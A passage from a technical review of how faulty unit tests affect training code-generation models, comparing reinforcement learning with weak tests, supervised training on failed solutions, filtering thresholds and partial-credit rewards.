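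The extra tests had faults too, which may have hidden some of the harm from weak tests. Zhang examined all 2,821 rewarded programs that failed the extra tests and could confirm only 48% as wrong. Many of the others failed because of invalid inputs, time limits or extra tests that reject correct code. False negatives could therefore have held back the models trained with the extra tests.

Its models and problems are also much smaller than those in AceReason-Nemotron. An MBPP exercise usually needs only a short function, so a model has fewer chances to write a correct program that is too slow. Chen and colleagues named slow programs as one likely cause of the collapse, and a longer run would give a model more time to learn from them. Zhang's result shows that weak tests don't always do much harm over 400 steps, but it doesn't rule out a later collapse in a larger model.

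Zhang also describes experiments by Egashira and colleagues (2026), who deliberately added errors to arithmetic rewards. When false positives followed a consistent pattern, the effect on training ranged from a plateau to complete collapse. The damage depended more on which wrong answers were rewarded than on how many. This could explain why two datasets with similar false positive rates might have very different effects.

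Zhang tested a way to predict, before training, which problems would reward wrong programs. Zhang sampled 16 programs per problem from the starting model and, among those that passed the original tests, calculated the share that failed the extra tests. This share had a rank correlation of 0.80 with how often the problem later rewarded wrong programs. On problems where at least one sampled program passed the original tests but failed the extra ones, 46% of the programs rewarded in training failed the extra tests, compared with 2% on the other problems. Other projects could use this check to choose which problems to drop or repair first, but they would need a second, stronger test suite.

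### Why failed programs can help supervised training

In supervised training, the model learns to imitate complete solutions, often written by a stronger model, and tests only determine which solutions are included. In several experiments, removing solutions that failed the tests made the trained model worse.

He, Choi and colleagues collected one DeepSeek-R1 solution for each of 46,600 problems and used the solutions to train Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct. Training on all of them raised the model's pass@1 on the 105 LiveCodeBench problems from 17.0% to 32.9%, compared with 25.2% when it trained on only the 13,000 solutions that passed HardTests.

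The filter removed 72% of the data, so the comparison reflects differences in quantity as much as correctness. It also removed solutions that nobody had shown to be wrong, because HardTests has tests for only 26,600 problems. At least 20,000 of the 33,600 discarded solutions therefore had no tests to run against. He, Choi and colleagues conclude that more problems matter more here than correct solutions.

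Ahmad, Narenthiran and colleagues (2025), in *OpenCodeReasoning*, controlled for quantity. They trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on DeepSeek-R1's solutions to CodeContests problems:

| Solutions in the training set | Number | LiveCodeBench | CodeContests |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 445,618 | 54.1% | 16.6% |
| Only those that passed the tests | 151,251 | 47.0% | 15.3% |
| The same number that failed | 151,251 | 52.3% | 15.5% |

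Training on the failed solutions produced a LiveCodeBench score 5.3 points higher than training on the passing ones. Ahmad and colleagues found that the failed solutions came from harder problems, which probably made them more useful for training. Some may also have been correct, since the CodeContests tests reject many correct programs.

Gureja, Tommasone and colleagues (2025), in *Verification Limits Code LLM Training*, separated correctness from difficulty by choosing a passing and a failing solution to the same problem for 41,000 examples. They trained Cohere's Command 7B model on the passing solutions and, separately, on the failing ones. The model trained on passing solutions scored 3 points higher on average. Correct solutions are therefore better, all else being equal, but a filter that favours easy problems can cancel out the benefit.

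Gureja and colleagues also varied how strictly they filtered solutions to synthetic problems, always keeping 70,000. Requiring a solution to pass two tests instead of one raised the average score by 3 points, but requiring three or four lowered it again, partly because the stricter rule removed more of the hard problems. Many solutions had failed because of bad tests. In a sample of 300, 49% of those that failed the model-written tests passed tests written by programmers.

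A looser threshold can recover some of these solutions. When the tests targeted edge cases, keeping solutions that passed at least 70% of them raised the score on LBPP, a difficult programming benchmark, by about 1 point. When the tests were simpler and written from the problem statement alone, the same threshold lowered the score by 0.5 points. A mostly correct program may still fail a few demanding tests, but failures on simple tests are more likely to come from a basic mistake.

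The benefit of failed solutions may depend on having a stronger teacher. He, Choi and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B on its own solutions to 4,989 problems, with one solution per problem:

| Solutions in the training set | pass@1 | pass@5 | pass@10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 38.5% | 52.0% | 56.2% |
| Failed the tests | 34.0% | 48.4% | 54.9% |
| Chosen at random | 32.8% | 50.9% | 57.1% |
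| Passed the tests | 36.0% | 55.2% | 60.0% |

Training on passing solutions gave the best results of the three choices on every measure, although all three lowered pass@1. Training on the random set gave a pass@1 score 1.2 points lower than training on the failed set, even though the random set should have contained more correct solutions. Differences of about a point on these 105 problems may therefore be due to chance, including some of the pass@1 differences in the reinforcement learning experiment.

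Reinforcement learning is closer to this experiment than to imitating DeepSeek-R1, because the model learns from its own answers. A smaller model can learn from a much stronger model's failed solution, which may contain thousands of words of useful reasoning before a mistake near the end. But when a model gets a reward for its own wrong program, the update only makes it more likely to write something it could already write.

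Tests also have a larger role in reinforcement learning than in supervised training. A supervised project runs them once, so a wrong solution that passes is one example among thousands. In reinforcement learning, the same gap in the tests can reward the same mistake each time the model attempts the problem, and each reward makes the mistake more common. A reinforcement learning project also cannot ignore the tests, as Ahmad and colleagues did with their unfiltered set, because giving every solution the same reward provides no learning signal.

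Dataset size seems to matter less in reinforcement learning than it did in the experiments with DeepSeek-R1's solutions. In one stage of training on mathematics, Chen and colleagues' model scored 65.9% on the AIME 2024 contest when trained on 2,200 hard problems, compared with 63.3% when trained on the full set of 49,000. If this also holds for code, a strict filter can discard many problems without harming training, as long as it keeps enough of the hard ones.

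In reinforcement learning, the closest equivalent to a looser threshold is partial credit for programs that pass some of the tests. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2026) compares partial and all-or-nothing rewards in controlled experiments with GRPO and a similar algorithm, RLOO. It concludes that partial credit can help but can also mislead, and recommends rewards better aligned with fully correct programs.
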